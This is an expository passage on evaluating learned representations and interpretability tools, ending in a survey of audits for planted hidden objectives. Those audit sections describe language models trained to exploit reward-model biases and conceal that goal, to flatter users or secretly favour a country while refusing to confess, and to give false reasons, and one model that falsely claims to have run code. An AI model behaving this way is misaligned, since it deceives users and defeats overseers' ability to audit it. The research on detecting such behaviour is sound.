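The tester ignores the signs and pairs each variable with a different factor. Pairing u with size and v with position gives an average of 0.8, and the other pairing gives 0.6. The score is the higher of the two, 0.8. A network would score 1 if its u were position times minus three and its v were size. This is reasonable because a network need not use the same units or order as the program.

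Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. Let s and p be size and position, uncorrelated and each scaled to have variance 1. If u = (s + p)/√2 and v = (s − p)/√2, then u and v together determine both factors exactly, but every correlation has absolute value 0.71, so the score is 0.71. If u and v are both copies of s, the network has lost the position entirely, but the score is still 0.5. If large balls usually appeared on the right, so that size and position had a correlation of 0.9, the two copies of s would score 0.95.

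Testers can prevent this inflation by varying the factors independently in the test data. They can also use rank correlation, which gives the highest score to any variable that always rises or always falls with the factor, even if the relationship is curved. Neither remedy helps with a variable such as the ball's distance from the middle of the picture, which depends entirely on position but may have no correlation with it.

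Other scores measure disentanglement, the degree to which a model keeps the factors in separate variables. The mutual information gap is one of them. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another. For each factor, let I₁ be its mutual information with the internal variable that reveals most about it, I₂ that with the runner-up, and H the factor's own entropy, which is the number of bits needed to specify it. Then

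mutual information gap = the average, over the factors, of (I₁ − I₂)/H.

For two factors A and B that are independent fair coin flips, H is one bit each.

| Internal variables | Mutual information gap | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and a second copy of A | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and "A differs from B" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second model separates the factors perfectly but loses half the available marks because it stores A twice. The third stores B only in combination with A, so neither of its variables gives any information about B alone. Whether either of these is a fault depends on what the model is for. The duplicate is a problem for an investigator who wants to change A by editing a single variable, but not for one who only wants to read A.

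Locatello, Bauer and colleagues compared six disentanglement scores on seven collections of images with known factors in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Five of the scores tended to rank models similarly, though the agreement was strong on some collections and only mild on others. The exception was modularity, which measures whether each internal variable depends on at most one factor. Modularity would give the model with two copies of A the highest possible score, which may be one reason it disagrees with scores such as the mutual information gap. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes that the scores do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

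### What unlabelled data cannot identify

Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method is guaranteed to find independent latent factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions. For example, suppose s and p in the ball pictures both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Then (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. A second program could choose these two quantities at random, work out s and p from them, and draw the ball. It would produce exactly the same pictures as the first program, equally often, so even unlimited pictures would not show which pair of variables the program had started from.

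The proof covers any independent factors with a probability density. One can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the factors together, then undo the stretching. This gives infinitely many sets of new variables. Each new variable depends on all the old ones, but the data stay the same.

The team then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods designed to separate factors, each with six settings and 50 random seeds. The method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without using the known factors. When they chose settings using one score on one dataset, then used those settings on a different dataset and judged the result by a different score, the model did at least as well as a randomly selected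 one only 54.9% of the time.

The theorem rules out only learning without assumptions, and real data often come with useful information. Locatello and colleagues recommend using a few labels, groups of related examples or the order of frames in a video. For example, if the ball moves without changing size between two pictures, a learner that knows only one factor differs can reject the variables (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2, because both have changed.

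The practical benefits of disentanglement are also uncertain. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples, as they were expected to. The researchers advise caution about this result, since few of their models separated the factors well.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Labels provide information that the pictures alone lack, but that information may not be enough to identify the intermediate variables. This is easiest to see in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network translates the input into named concepts and a fixed logical rule computes the label from them. The designers supply the rule, so the network only has to learn the concepts, usually from labels alone.

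*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a neuro-symbolic system fits the labels as well as possible using concepts that do not match their names. In the paper's example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light always gives the right label. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

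A standard test of these systems is adding handwritten digits. The network takes two images and predicts a digit for each, a rule adds the digits, and only the sum is labeled. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3, and the data contain only the sums 0 + 1 and 2 + 3. A network that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 still gets every sum right, so its label accuracy is 100%, but its concept accuracy, the share of digits it predicts correctly, is 0%. Adding 0 + 2 to the data would expose the error, because the network would predict 1 and 3, which sum to 4 instead of 2.

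Wider coverage does not always remove the shortcuts. The car can learn its shortcut even from data that include every combination of lights and pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues consider the rule itself the main cause, but the data, the training objective and the network's design also affect how many shortcuts there are. Their formula counts all the possible mappings from true concepts to reported concepts that produce the right label for every combination in the data. One of these is the intended mapping, and the rest are shortcuts.

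Suppose the data now contain all 16 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 3, and the network reads both images together, so its report for one may depend on the other. Two ordered pairs have a sum of 1, and the network may report either pair for each of them, which gives 2² possibilities. The three pairs with a sum of 2 give 3³, and so on. Multiplying across all the sums gives 1 × 4 × 27 × 256 × 27 × 4 × 1, or 2,985,984 mappings, and only one of them reports every pair correctly. The same count shows how much remedies from the 2023 paper would help here.

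| What the training requires | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| Right sums | 2,985,984 |
| Right sums and products | 4,096 |
| Right sums, with a different report for each pair | 3,456 |
| Right sums and products, with a different report for each pair | 64 |
| Right sums, with each image read separately | 1 |

Predicting products as well as sums determines which two digits are present, but not their order. If the network must also be able to reconstruct the digits from its concepts, it has to assign different concepts to different pairs. Reading each image separately works best here because the network can get 0 + 0 right only by reading both images as 0, which then determines the other digits. Separate reading works less well when the data lack useful pairs, since the network that swapped 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 also read each image separately.

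*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule. If swapping two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied, no number of labels is enough to distinguish them. Training never uses a variable's name, so calling one "pedestrian" does not give it that meaning, though designers may assume it does, as it would in an ordinary program.

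One remedy is to label some of the concepts directly, which removes shortcuts but costs money. In a later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude that no effective remedy yet avoids substantial labelling. They also describe systems that indicate when they are uncertain about concepts, for instance by training an ensemble of networks and checking where they disagree. Someone who only needs sums of digits from the same source doesn't need these remedies, because the shortcut gives the right answers there.

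### Reading a variable with a probe

Most networks have no named concepts, so researchers use probes to look for concepts in the activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from another model's activations. If the probe succeeds on activations it was not trained on, those activations must contain information about the variable.

A probe's success can be weak evidence that the network computed the variable. In the bit-string example, a probe with its own hidden layer can learn "bit 1 differs from bit 2" from the raw string, so it would also succeed on a network that passed its inputs along unchanged. A linear probe, which can only compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, cannot learn this from the raw string. Its success is therefore better evidence that the network computed the variable, although a linear probe can also succeed on a layer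 with random weights. Researchers should run the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network for comparison.

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, show why these comparisons matter. They trained networks on operations such as modular addition and the composition of permutations, then tested them for mathematical concepts they had not been explicitly taught. One was the subgroup, a set in which combining any two members gives another member, like the even numbers under addition modulo 100. For some subgroups, linear probes reliably detected whether both inputs were members. But one type of network received its inputs as a list with a separate position for each element. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a probe could easily detect membership from this list alone, by learning which positions belong to the subgroup.

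They also looked for signs of the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition, but found none. Accuracy on questions involving it rose in step with overall accuracy, and no network could reliably add zero to a number it had never seen in training. The researchers leave open whether the networks failed to learn the idea or the tests failed to detect it.

Defenders of probing have proposed several safeguards. One is to check how well the probe learns arbitrary labels, because high accuracy is weak evidence if the probe can memorise anything. Others are to report the probe's complexity alongside its accuracy, or to measure how briefly the labels can be described given the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) review this debate in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and say it was never settled. None of these safeguards shows whether the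 network uses the variable.

### Swapping activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by changing it and observing the output. For example, they might hypothesize that a language model adds two-digit numbers by computing a carry, as people do on paper. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 for 18 + 11 = 29. A researcher runs the model on both sums and copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 81 instead of 91 to the first sum. The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

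A network may spread one variable over many units, so the researcher needs an alignment map that collects it in one place. The map transforms the activations into new coordinates, the researcher swaps one or more of those coordinates, and the reverse map turns the result back into activations. Researchers usually train the map so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer, then score it on new pairs of inputs. They have usually allowed only rotations or other linear maps.

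Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without such a restriction, the test becomes almost meaningless. Given a network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes the two match perfectly. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild. They include that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. Each layer's activations then still contain all the information in the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can in effect compute the algorithm's answer from them and select activations that make the network output it.

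This also happened in practice, even with networks that could not do the task. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one internal variable records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in untrained language models with random weights.

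Two controls, the untrained network and a set of new names, exposed the problem. When the names in the test differed from those used to train the map, the score was low, so the map had not found a general representation of word order. Sutter and colleagues think such tests of generalisation should be central to this kind of research. With linear maps, the score rose roughly in line with the network's ability as the network learned the task, as one would expect from a meaningful test.

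This result supports the restriction to linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had not yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, although small recurrent networks have such variables. The restriction may therefore exclude little of importance. But it is still an assumption about how networks store information, and the paper notes that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

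Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead. They fitted one to Pythia-1b, a small language model, so that swapping the gender of a sentence's subject switched the verb between singular and plural. English has no such rule, and the model does not follow one. But its activations have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely. The map converted differences along the first direction into changes along the second.

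Nobody would believe that a model uses a nonsensical rule like this, but people might believe that it uses the carry in addition. The language model Llama 3.1 8B got 99.1% of two-digit sums right, and the researchers found a linear map whose swaps mostly changed the tens digit as the carry hypothesis predicts. Again the map had linked two directions, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without, and another that raised or lowered the answer by ten. When the researchers deleted both directions from the activations, the model still got 98.8% of sums right. This is strong evidence that the model did not depend on them, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

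Maps limited to rotations had failed to find the carry in this model, so a tighter limit offers some protection, but the researchers proved that rotations can create the same illusion under stricter conditions. They suggest also checking how the direction that separates a variable's values relates to the direction that steers the output. Pythia does follow the rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, and in that case the direction that separated the subjects also steered the verb. For the two false variables, the directions were at right angles.

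Other researchers, replying to an earlier version of this criticism, argued that an intervention can use directions that normally have no effect without being misleading. Sutter and colleagues accept that passing the swap test is necessary but deny that it is enough. Deleting the supposed variable is an easy additional check.

### Explanation methods and known features

Probes and swaps test variables that researchers have thought of in advance. Some other tools are meant to show which variables matter without a prior hypothesis, and researchers can check these tools on data whose true structure they already know.

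Attribution methods give each part of an input, such as a pixel, a score for its importance to the model's answer. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested many of these methods on artificial images containing Tetris-like shapes, so they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. On tasks that a linear model could not solve, popular methods often did no better than random scores or a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The methods also gave very different explanations for networks of different designs.

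Pixels unrelated to the class may still matter to the model. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor is useless on its own, but an explanation that omitted it would misdescribe the classifier. A benchmark that gives credit only for features that distinguish the classes on their own will penalise the accurate explanation. To check whether this explains a low score, a tester can change the pixels the explanation highlights and see whether the model's output changes. This defence of a low-scoring method is less convincing if the method does no better than an edge detector, because someone who wants to find the relevant part of an image could use the edge detector instead.

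Sparse autoencoders look for features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from it:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

where σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, and the columns of W₂ are the dictionary's directions. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse. The hope is that each direction will correspond to one meaningful feature, such as a topic or a grammatical property.

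Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several of these scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 4,096 directions, and measured how well each one recovered the true directions. His measure was a version of the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs learned directions with true ones and averages their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. He then calculated the rank correlation between each indirect score and this measure of true recovery.

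| Indirect score | Entries of z used or deleted | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how well a probe can detect a concept from only a few entries of z. The number in the table is for concepts that combine features likely to be in the dictionary with features likely to be missing from it. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the entries most tied to one concept and tests whether this harms the probe for that concept more than the probes for other concepts. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that relies on a misleading cue, deletes the entries tied to the cue, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

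Chanin recommends abandoning the last two scores. Spurious correlation removal looked best with 10 deleted entries, but even then it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When he deleted 500 entries on a real language model, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

Sparse probing did much better, but it has the same weakness as accuracy in general. When the concept was a single feature likely to be in the dictionary, probes using 16 entries were more than 99% accurate for almost every autoencoder, although true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the probe's settings by cross-validation. Chanin found this version the most reliable of the scores he tested on a real model, although it still separated autoencoders of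 similar design poorly. He recommends similar improvements to the other scores.

The artificial activations are sums of fixed directions, and sparse autoencoders assume that activations have this form. If a real model stores some information in another way, a score could pass this test and still measure recovery poorly in that model. Chanin accepts that even the scores that passed his checks could be misleading for real language models.

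## Whether investigators can recover a planted rule from a trained model

Tools for looking inside a model may work less well for someone who does not know what to look for, and a blind test can check this. One party trains a model on a secret rule, and another studies the model and tries to identify the rule. The first party knows the rule, so it can judge whether the answer is correct.

### Casper's two challenges

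The MIT researcher Stephen Casper set two such tests in February 2023 and reviewed the results in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's parameters and activations to work out how it computes its answers. Casper wanted to try this on problems they had not chosen themselves. For each test, he published a small trained network and asked for the program that had produced its training labels, with an explanation of how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, the second with a reservation. Each basic solution took them about 24 working hours.

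The first network sorted MNIST digits into two classes with a test accuracy of 95.58%. Casper had said that one sentence could describe the labelling rule, and he supplied a picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer in two dimensions, and the images fell along the two arms of a V. The hint was at the far end of one arm, and its negative, with black and white swapped, lined up with the other. The network gave label 0 to images near the corner of the V and label 1 to the rest.

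The solvers therefore proposed a rule that subtracts one half from each pixel of the hint, multiplies the result by the matching pixel of the input, and adds up the products. The label is 0 if the total falls within a middle band and 1 otherwise. The rule matched 96.2% of the network's labels.

Casper's secret rule used the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the input's pixels and the hint's. The label was 1 if the distance was small or large, and 0 if it was medium. The two rules look different, but they are almost the same. If every pixel c of the hint is 0 or 1, and every pixel x of the input lies between 0 and 1, then

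Σ|x − c| = Σc − 2·Σx(c − ½).

The first term on the right is a constant, so the solvers' total determines Casper's distance. The match is only approximate for real digits because they have some grey pixels at their edges. Casper confirmed the solution.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account of the mechanism. They counted 48 neurons that detected the 1, another 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. When they held the 31 at their lowest activity, the network did no better than chance on images resembling the negative, while silencing the 48 barely affected those images. They then used a stricter check called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under their explanation. When they made all the permitted replacements at once, 93–94% of the labels stayed the same.

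Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but he regretted the hint because it had let someone else find the labelling rule by playing with the model, without studying its mechanism.

### The rule the transformer did not learn

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two integers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and gave a label of 0 or 1. Casper's program computed the true label from a running total z:

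1. Start with z = 0, and add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
4. Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and z < −3.
5. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

The third step makes the labels irregular. For example, when y = 100, the label is 0 for x = 51, 1 for x = 52 and 0 for x = 53.

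Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. It labelled 97.27% of the other half correctly, and 98.6% of all pairs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn nevertheless concluded that it had not learned the function. They argued that it had mostly memorised, in a compressed form, the shapes that the labels make when drawn as black and white squares on a 113 by 113 grid.

They first fixed the network's attention at its average values, which stops it from responding to the particular input. The network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly. In this simplified version, it only adds numbers stored for x to numbers stored for y, and two such sums explain nearly all its answers. The label is 1 if

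a₁(x) + b₁(y) > t₁ and a₂(x) + b₂(y) > t₂,

where a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ are lists with one number for each integer, and t₁ and t₂ are thresholds. The solvers call each of the two conditions a filter. The two filters joined by AND matched 97.9% of the simplified network's labels and 91.5% of the full network's.

Causal scrubbing further supported this explanation. In the full network, the investigators replaced everything except the two filter values with activations from other inputs. They also exchanged the filter values wherever the result of the AND would stay the same. Performance remained at about 94%.

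This is good evidence that the network depends on the two filters, but the lists of numbers do not by themselves prove that it memorised the labels. A transformer receives each integer as a separate symbol, so it has to store something for each one whatever rule it learns. One list could contain the values of x², and another those of 200√y. Two filters joined by AND have no obvious counterpart in Casper's program, which adds up the results of several tests, and this is a better reason to think that the network missed the function.

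Casper pointed out that the solution does not explain the network's mistakes. The mistakes were all near curved boundaries between the labels, while the network reproduced the irregular stripes from the third step very well. One possible reason is that a stripe depends only on x, and each value of x appeared in about 56 training pairs, more than enough to learn one stored number. The exact position of a curve depends on both integers, and the training pairs may leave a gap around it where either label would fit.

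The network that had not learned its rule scored higher on held-out data (97.27%) than the one that had (95.58%). These figures are not strictly comparable, because one network classified images and the other classified pairs of integers from a small grid. The 98.6% figure includes the training pairs, so it is not a held-out accuracy. Still, someone who knew only the scores would have had no reason to expect that the rule could be recovered only from the lower-scoring network.

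### Programs or interpolation

The solvers wanted to know what the model was doing and had worked out most of it, so they did not regard the second result as a failure. They did not expect the original labelling function to help them predict the model's behaviour any better.

Casper agreed that the explanation was thorough enough to deserve the win, but he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He thought researchers who pick convenient networks to study had encouraged a harmful belief that networks are "deep down" looking for programs. The network in this challenge seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby points. If most networks do that, he argued, even understanding a model very well may not teach anyone much about its subject, and people should expect little from attempts to explain large models thoroughly.

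The two readings are compatible, because the solvers were interested in the model and Casper in the process that had labelled its data. But a single network is weak evidence about networks in general, and Casper's first challenge produced a network with a simple, coherent rule. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) also found that some networks contain recoverable programs. They built an automatic method that turns small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, into Python code. The method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve by writing a program itself.

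### How much of a tiny network anyone can explain

A network can still be hard to explain when investigators know the rule it was meant to learn. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks that anyone can look up. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

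ARC uses "explanation" in an unusual sense, to mean an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its parameters without running it on examples. A good estimate should be at least as precise as one obtained by testing the network on random examples with the same amount of computing.

In the smallest case ARC describes, the network has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The network computes a score for each position and picks the position with the higher score. ARC showed that the difference between the scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions of the plane contains the input. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the line where the network changes its answer almost coincides with the correct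 line, x₀ = x₁.

The error rate follows from the angle between the lines. If the coefficients differ by a small fraction ε, the angle is about ε/2 in each of the two regions. The inputs come from a bell curve that makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the share of inputs between the lines is about ε/(2π). For ε = 1/2,048, that is about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have required tens of thousands of examples to reach the same precision.

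ARC also measures, in bits, how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. For this network the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two near-equalities. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | What ARC has explained |
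|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | All of it |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less all of it |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do |

In the largest of these networks, one neuron approximately tracks the largest number up to the previous step. Others track the largest number with one position left out. This is useful because leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position held it, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea into a handmade network that scores 99%. But most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the handmade one, and ARC could not turn the partial explanation into an adequate estimate of accuracy. A reader fitted simple formulas to four neurons with an R² of 0.992, but still considered this far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

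Those standards are much stricter than what most people mean by finding a model's rule. Anyone who knows that the 432-parameter network looks for the second-largest number can predict 95.3% of its answers, but there is still no account of how it gets them or why it fails on the rest. A later ARC paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), describes a method that beats sampling on wide networks with random starting weights. Those networks are untrained, so the problem of explaining a trained one remains.

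### A planted objective

Trainers can plant an objective in a large language model, even though the model has no single labelling rule. An objective is a goal that explains many separate behaviours. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of whether investigators can recover a planted objective. The test concerns reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training.

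The Anthropic researchers invented 52 biases that a reward model might have, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have them, then trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five. By default, the model's responses readily revealed its goal of getting high scores, so the researchers trained it to hide this.

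The planted objective, like a known labelling rule, gives investigators a correct answer to check their conclusions against. Without one, a team could offer a plausible account of a model's goals and nobody could tell whether it was right. The planted objective also raises the same problem of rival rules. A model with 47 separate habits would behave exactly the same on the 47 trained biases as a model that does whatever it believes reward models like. The researchers could tell the two apart only by testing biases they had left out of the training. Planting an objective is harder than writing a labelling rule, because the researchers have to check that training produced the objective they intended.

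Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Anthropic showed them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its root cause and all the other behaviours that shared it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data.

The training data mattered so much because a small part of it described the biases. Once a team found those documents, it could read the full list of biases or ask the model what it knew about reward models. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. That team gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active, and used those features to find the documents. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same sentence, worked equally well.

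The autoencoder was more useful than searching the data when the clue was less direct. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about reward-model biases. Switching those features on and off also showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

The success of three out of four teams is therefore better evidence that people can find a model's objective when they also have its training data than that they can find it from the model alone. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything.

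### Success rates in automated audits

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent and have it play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported that a single agent succeeded in only 13% of attempts, partly because agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may not hold for other models. Another agent, which conducts hundreds of conversations with a model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

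Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in language models, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country's interests. They trained four models with each behaviour, 56 in all, and trained every model not to confess. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second language model to write many varied passages of plain text for the target model to continue. The scoring was generous in that the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

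How the researchers planted a behaviour affected success about as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosing it. All the models displayed their planted behaviours more than the original model did, so a behaviour can be clearly present and still hard to identify.

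*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a later tool that pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. An agent found the behaviour in about 83–91% of runs with this tool, compared with 42–44% without it. But the test covered only the models trained on documents, and the text-continuation tool in *AuditBench* had already reached 83–87% on those models.

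### Accurate models with unrecoverable rules

The models in these audits have no accuracy in the usual sense, because no rule assigns a right answer to every prompt. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules that determine the right answer to each prompt. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the facts. They kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on validation examples.

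An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, proposed a rule and used it to predict other decisions. In some runs it also received the output of an interpretability tool. The most useful tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision. The table shows results for the models that were not trained to explain themselves. The last two columns give the F1 score for naming the facts that the tree uses.

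| Facts in the tree | Predictions correct: decisions only | With relevance patching | F1 for the facts: decisions only | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

The models were highly accurate at every depth, but the agent recovered very little of the deepest trees. The researchers kept the two answers roughly balanced, so always giving the same answer would score between 50% and 60%. Relevance patching helped the agent find the right facts much more than it improved the agent's predictions of decisions, which also require knowing the thresholds.

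Part of the difficulty is a shortage of examples. A tree that tests four facts has 16 end points, and ten random inputs reach fewer than eight of them on average. Even a program built to look for decision trees correctly predicted only 58.2% of the decisions at that depth. But the model's parameters contain the whole tree, so a good enough tool for examining them could recover the parts that the examples miss. Most of the tools that Zhong and colleagues tried, including sparse autoencoders, added almost nothing to what the model's decisions on the ten inputs already revealed.

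Asking the models to explain their decisions helped only if they had been trained to give true reasons. An agent that read those reasons correctly predicted 81.8% of the models' decisions, averaged over all depths. With models trained to give false reasons, the agent predicted 73.1% correctly, slightly worse than the 75.0% it achieved by ignoring the reasons.

The poor results for internal tools may partly reflect how these models were trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the *Pando* training had damaged the models' general abilities, reducing their scores for ordinary conversation to 85.7% of the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered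 most. This is a correlation for one tool, but it suggests that a failure to recover a planted rule can result from how the rule was planted as well as from the tool's limitations.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested how a model learns from new examples, as the inductive bias probe does. They fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already had the behaviour in some hidden form learned it more readily than one that did not. When all the parameters could change, both learned it and the difference disappeared.

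The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they came from, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because they displayed their behaviours clearly. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. The language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. When fine-tuning could change only 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced for this behaviour. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had failed to elicit from it. An auditor still has to think of a behaviour before testing for it, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

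## When high accuracy does indicate the right structure

A high score is sometimes nearly enough to identify the rule a model has learned. It is much better evidence if the test covers enough different conditions, or if there are good reasons to expect the model to learn the true rule before another rule that scores equally well.

### Doing well under every shift

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does well enough under a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, including a classifier that chooses labels. A causal model is a causal graph and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes.

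The shifts in the theorem are local interventions. Each one changes a variable independently of the other variables, for instance by fixing its value or by swapping 0 and 1. The agent must do well whichever relevant variables change, and also under every mixture in which one change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

The proof relies on the mixtures. Suppose an agent guesses whether a patient has a lung disease, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It sees nothing about the patient, but it knows which shift has taken place. A tester wants to find p, the probability of disease if everyone smokes. The tester mixes a population in which everyone smokes (a share q of the patients) with one in which everyone has the disease (a share 1 − q). "Yes" is then right with probability qp + (1 − q), and "no" with probability q(1 − p). The two are equal when

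q = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

If the agent switches from "yes" to "no" as q rises past 0.714, p must be 0.3. The tester then repeats the procedure with a population in which nobody smokes. If the switch comes at 0.556, the probability of disease is 0.1, so smoking raises the risk by 20 percentage points. The tester learns this from the scoring rule and a series of yes-or-no answers. Richens and Everitt show how to extend the method from the variables that directly affect the score to their causes, then to the causes of those, and so on. It works in all but a few finely tuned environments.

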